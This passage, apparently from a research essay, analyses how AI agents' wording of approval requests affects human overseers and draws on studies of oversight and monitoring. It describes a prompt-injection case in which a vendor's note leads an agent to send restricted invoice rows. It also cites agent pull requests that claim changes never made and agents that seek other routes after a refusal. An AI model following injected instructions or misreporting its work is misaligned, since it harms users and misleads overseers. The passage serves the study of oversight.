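Suppose again that the starting odds are 32 to 1 and *k* is 3. A harmful action takes 80 hours to repair and a safe one saves an hour, so the overseer approves when the odds that the action is safe exceed 80 to 1. The values of *d* are illustrative.

| | Chance of finding the problem (d) | Odds after finding nothing, plain wording | Odds after finding nothing, favourable wording | Harmful actions approved, plain wording | Harmful actions approved, favourable wording |
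|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly check, carried out | 95% | 647 | 1,940 | 5% | 5% |
| Scattered evidence | 50% | 65 | 194 | 0% | 50% |
| Missing knowledge | 0% | 32 | 97 | 0% | 100% |

Wording can change the decision on a harmful action only if the overseer found nothing wrong with it, so the suggestion effect on harmful actions cannot exceed 1 − d. That limit is 5 points for the overseer who checks thoroughly and 100 points for the one who lacks the knowledge to judge. The actual effect may be far smaller. For example, if repairs took only 10 hours, all three overseers would approve everything they found no fault with under either wording, so the effect would be zero. In the table, an overseer who rejects every harmful action also rejects every safe one, so the zeros aren't a sign of skill.

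### Costly checks

The first row of the table assumes that the overseer carries out the check, but the wording can affect that too. For someone who would otherwise approve, a check pays off only when the action is harmful and the check reveals it. Its value is therefore

(1 − p) × d × H,

where *p* is the perceived probability that the action is safe. If repairs take 20 hours, the check is worth 0.03 × 0.95 × 20 = 0.57 hours, or about 34 minutes, after the plain description. The favourable description lowers the perceived chance of harm from 3% to about 1%, which reduces the value to about 12 minutes. If the check takes 20 minutes, a rational overseer makes it after reading the plain description and skips it after reading the favourable one. They then approve 5% of harmful actions in the first case and all of them in the second, although the wording would not have changed an unchecked decision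 at these stakes.

Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, but there is evidence that a little extra work changes how people review an AI system's output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, though the researchers had written it themselves, and participants said whether it was right. Half the participants, chosen at random, also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong.

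Those participants corrected the AI less often. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66%. Accuracy did not differ in a model that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. Beck and colleagues describe a weak tendency to avoid work by reporting fewer errors.

This burden came from disagreeing rather than checking, since both groups had to read the same table to judge the figure. It resembles the penalty for rejection that lowered the threshold for approval in the earlier model. Overseers often face a similar burden because, after rejecting a request, they may have to explain what the agent should do instead or do the job themselves. The small gain in accuracy would not reassure them much, because accuracy counts a needless rejection and a missed error equally, while an overseer may lose one hour to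 a needless rejection and fifty to a missed error.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in an earlier survey missed fewer errors and were more accurate. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours suspicious participants. In a queue where 3% of requests are harmful, the same suspicion would mostly block useful work. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions swayed anyone.

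### Scattered evidence

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so an overseer could not tell from the request alone that sending the file would break the user's restriction. The overseer would have to connect the request to a step the agent took much earlier.

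This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a study by Hossain and colleagues. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using one of four displays, and half the requests were harmful.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Difference | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
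| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 points | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 points | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Policy and full log, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 points | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, linked to their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 points | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description. If one person's decisions correlate at 0.2, as assumed earlier, that drop is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. People given only the short description approved more than half of the harmful requests, and an overseer who reads only an agent's summary is in much the same position.

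The last step, from the log to the linked summary, changed only the presentation. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. The summary may therefore have helped a lot or not at all. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

The extra facts take time and effort to read. Decisions with the linked summary took 17 seconds longer than those with the short description, or about 11 minutes a day for someone with 40 requests. Participants also rated the two fuller displays as much more demanding. Because of the approval fatigue described earlier, some overseers would stop reading the log after a few days, and a 20-minute session is too short to show how many.

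The researchers ensured that the linked summaries were correct. In real use, their design relies on software that records what the agent does and never reads the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues warn that such a summary is "a new point of trust", since a confident but wrong one could create the automation bias it is meant to reduce. The warning applies more strongly when the agent writes the summary, because the agent then chooses which of forty steps to tell the overseer about.

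Assembling the evidence for people doesn't reliably improve their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Checks that miss the defect

Even when all the evidence is available, people have to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

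Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether they have caught a problem.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases. This produced evidence of the defect in 35, and they recognised what the evidence meant in 30. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not have exposed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

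Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The five-minute difference must include time spent repairing the code after finding the fault, so it overstates the time that checking alone added.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They checked about as often as before, but aimed their checks better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is tentative because those 11 cases came from only six people.

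Many participants in this study treated passing tests as a sign that the work was correct, although the researchers had told them the tests were incomplete. An agent might truthfully write "all tests pass" in an approval request. However, the study did not vary the agent's wording, so it measures missed defects, not the effect of a suggestion.

### Missing knowledge

In the same study, beginner programmers fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not help. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. One participant, who had accepted the code after running the tests, said, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation".

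The emissions experiment has two more examples of people who had all the evidence but could not interpret it. Participants caught 82% of errors when the AI system's figure contained a wrong digit, and about 77% when it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for which figures count, although the rules were on the screen. In another table, the AI system's figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted the figure, because recognising that it was right required knowing the two ways to account for purchased electricity.

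Participants seem to have judged by what they could see and understand, without realising that it was not enough. They were not simply guessing, because both results are worse than chance, and they were not simply deferring to the AI system, because most of them rejected a correct answer in the second example. This complicates the prediction that an overseer without the necessary knowledge will depend on the agent's account. The prediction may hold mainly for people who realise that they lack that knowledge.

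An agent can also give a reason, which the system in this experiment did not. If the figure had come with the sentence "this is the market-based total, as the rules require", many participants might have accepted the figure, whether or not the sentence was true. They could not have evaluated the reason, but it would have let them settle a question they could not answer themselves.

This limited evidence is nearly all there is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on human oversight as largely conceptual or based on "mostly artificial verification tasks". Participants in such tasks could usually find the answer if they tried, so the tasks leave out overseers who could not. The unverifiable West Point rounds, which the analysis of automation bias excluded, come closest to this situation, though the cadets lacked a view of part of the aircraft, not the knowledge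 to interpret it. With little extra work, Kahn and colleagues could still use these rounds to test the prediction that wording matters more when people cannot check. The prediction would gain support if the label "extensive testing" swayed cadets more in the rounds they could not verify.

### Tests of the agent's own description

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which trained reviewers judge the same action with different descriptions written by the AI that proposes it. No such experiment seems to exist yet, although there may be a similar one in medical research.

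The closest evidence comes from pull requests that agents submit with a description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 such requests matched the code. They flagged 406 (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent. Developers accepted 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the rest. In a sample the researchers classified by hand, the most common fault was claiming changes the agent had not made.

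The data don't show that professional reviewers detect misleading descriptions. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and developers accepted only 8 of those 234. Many may have been unfinished attempts, since the paper advises reviewers to look for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer can reject an empty change without noticing that its description is misleading. Among the other four agents, developers accepted 107 of 172 flagged requests, or 62%, compared with about 82% of their other requests. Excluding Copilot therefore reduces the gap in acceptance rates from 52 percentage points to 20.

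The remaining gap isn't a suggestion effect either. A description that claims nonexistent changes is factually wrong, and the automatic score can't detect slanted adjectives. It compares things like the description's length with the size of the change, and the file types the description mentions with those the agent edited. In a validation sample, about a quarter of the requests it flagged were not clearly inconsistent, and it missed nearly half of the clearly inconsistent ones.

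*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at the style of descriptions instead, using the same collection of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent that often organised its descriptions with headings and lists. Developers merged 82.6% of its requests, the highest share of the five agents, and half of its completed requests were closed or merged within about a minute. Few people can review a substantial change that quickly, so many of these developers may have looked at the code earlier or not at all. Codex also made smaller changes than most of the other agents, and Watanabe and colleagues say simpler or better code could explain the association between style and merging.

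Who submits a pull request may matter more than how it is worded. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics had the strongest association with whether developers merged them. An observational study of wording would have to separate the effect of the description from the effects of the agent that wrote it, the person who submitted it and the code itself, so it would be far easier to randomise the description.

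### Refusing, asking for evidence and consulting someone else

An overseer who can't check an action can refuse it, ask for more evidence or consult a second source instead of accepting the agent's account. Each option can weaken the influence of the agent's wording, but each has drawbacks.

Refusing every action of a certain type is the most reliable protection, because the wording of a request then can't sway the overseer. At starting odds of 97 to 3, refusing all of 100 requests loses 97 hours of useful work and avoids three repairs. This saves a net 143 hours if each repair takes 80 hours, but loses a net 37 if each takes 20. Blanket refusal therefore makes sense for severe harms and is wasteful for moderate ones. An agent with a task still to finish may also respond to a refusal by trying another route to the same result. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish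 between denying a single action and ruling out an entire approach. The emissions experiment suggests that the tools should also make refusing easy, because people disagree less often when disagreeing takes work.

Asking for evidence takes time and helps only if the overseer knows what to ask for. Asking "Are you sure this is safe?" prompts the agent to write more prose, while software can answer "Show me every program that has read this table in the past month" without the agent's help. But an overseer who can ask the second question usually has the relevant knowledge already. An administrator who doesn't understand firewalls may simply find a longer explanation more persuasive, without being able to check it.

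Overseers who look past the agent's account to the original material have to work harder and can still be misled. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. Supervision helped avoid more of the traps, but it narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load, and some of the designs still worked.

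A second source can supply the knowledge that the overseer lacks. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software on 120 harmful and 120 legitimate actions, it passed 7 of the harmful ones and 113 of the legitimate ones, and raised an alert or reported missing evidence for the rest. A legitimate action was about 16 times as likely to pass as a harmful one, so a pass would raise starting odds of 32 to 1 to more than 500 to 1. That is a much stronger signal than a favourable description with a *k* of 3, and the overseer needs no special knowledge to use it.

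In a test using scripted variations on 24 scenarios, the monitor's detection of violations spread over several steps fell from 69 of 80 to 60 when attackers adapted to it, and to 51 when the records were incomplete. Blocking everything the monitor did not pass also stopped some legitimate work. With complete records, blocking reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100 of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other. With incomplete records, the share completed fell to 76.7%. The monitor checks whether an action breaks a restriction the user has stated, so it can't show an administrator whether a firewall change that breaks no stated restriction is a bad idea.

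To check the change, the administrator needs a colleague who understands firewalls. If repairs take 80 hours and the colleague would find 95% of problems, the consultation is worth up to about 51 minutes of work, because the administrator can then approve safe changes they would otherwise refuse. The colleague should look at the change itself. If they see only the agent's summary, its wording may sway them too.

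### An experiment with two professions

Researchers could test whether wording matters more when people can't check a request by giving database administrators and network engineers the same deletions and firewall changes. Each request would be familiar to one profession and unfamiliar to the other, so a difference in wording's effect between familiar and unfamiliar requests could not come from the requests themselves.

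Each reviewer would handle 40 requests a day for 24 working days. One request in 20 would be harmful, which makes 48 per person, and the software would block them all. They would fall into four equal groups:

- requests in the reviewer's own field, with all the evidence on the screen;
- requests in their own field, with evidence that takes ten minutes to retrieve;
- requests in their own field, with evidence scattered through a twelve-step log;
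- requests in the other profession's field, with all the evidence on the screen.

An agent would write a plain and a favourable description of every action, and the researchers would make sure that both disclosed the same facts. Each reviewer would see one of the two, chosen at random. They could approve, refuse, ask the agent a question or consult a colleague, and the software would record how long each took.

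Because every reviewer works under all four conditions, the study would need an estimated 170 to 230 people in total, rather than per group as estimated earlier, to detect whether a 15-point wording effect in one condition is half as large in another. A separate set of requests could include false summaries, as Hossain and colleagues propose, to measure how often reviewers catch them.

If the favourable wording adds 2 points to approvals of harmful requests when the evidence is on the screen and 15 points when the request is outside the reviewer's field, then being able to judge an action protects overseers from the wording. Studies of ordinary users who had little to check would then predict approvals outside an overseer's field reasonably well, but approvals within it poorly. If the wording adds about the same in all four conditions, better evidence will not protect overseers, and a company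 would do better to stop agents from writing their own descriptions. Reviewers might also refuse nearly everything outside their field. The wording would then have little effect there, but safe changes would go unapproved and reviewers would spend hours consulting colleagues.
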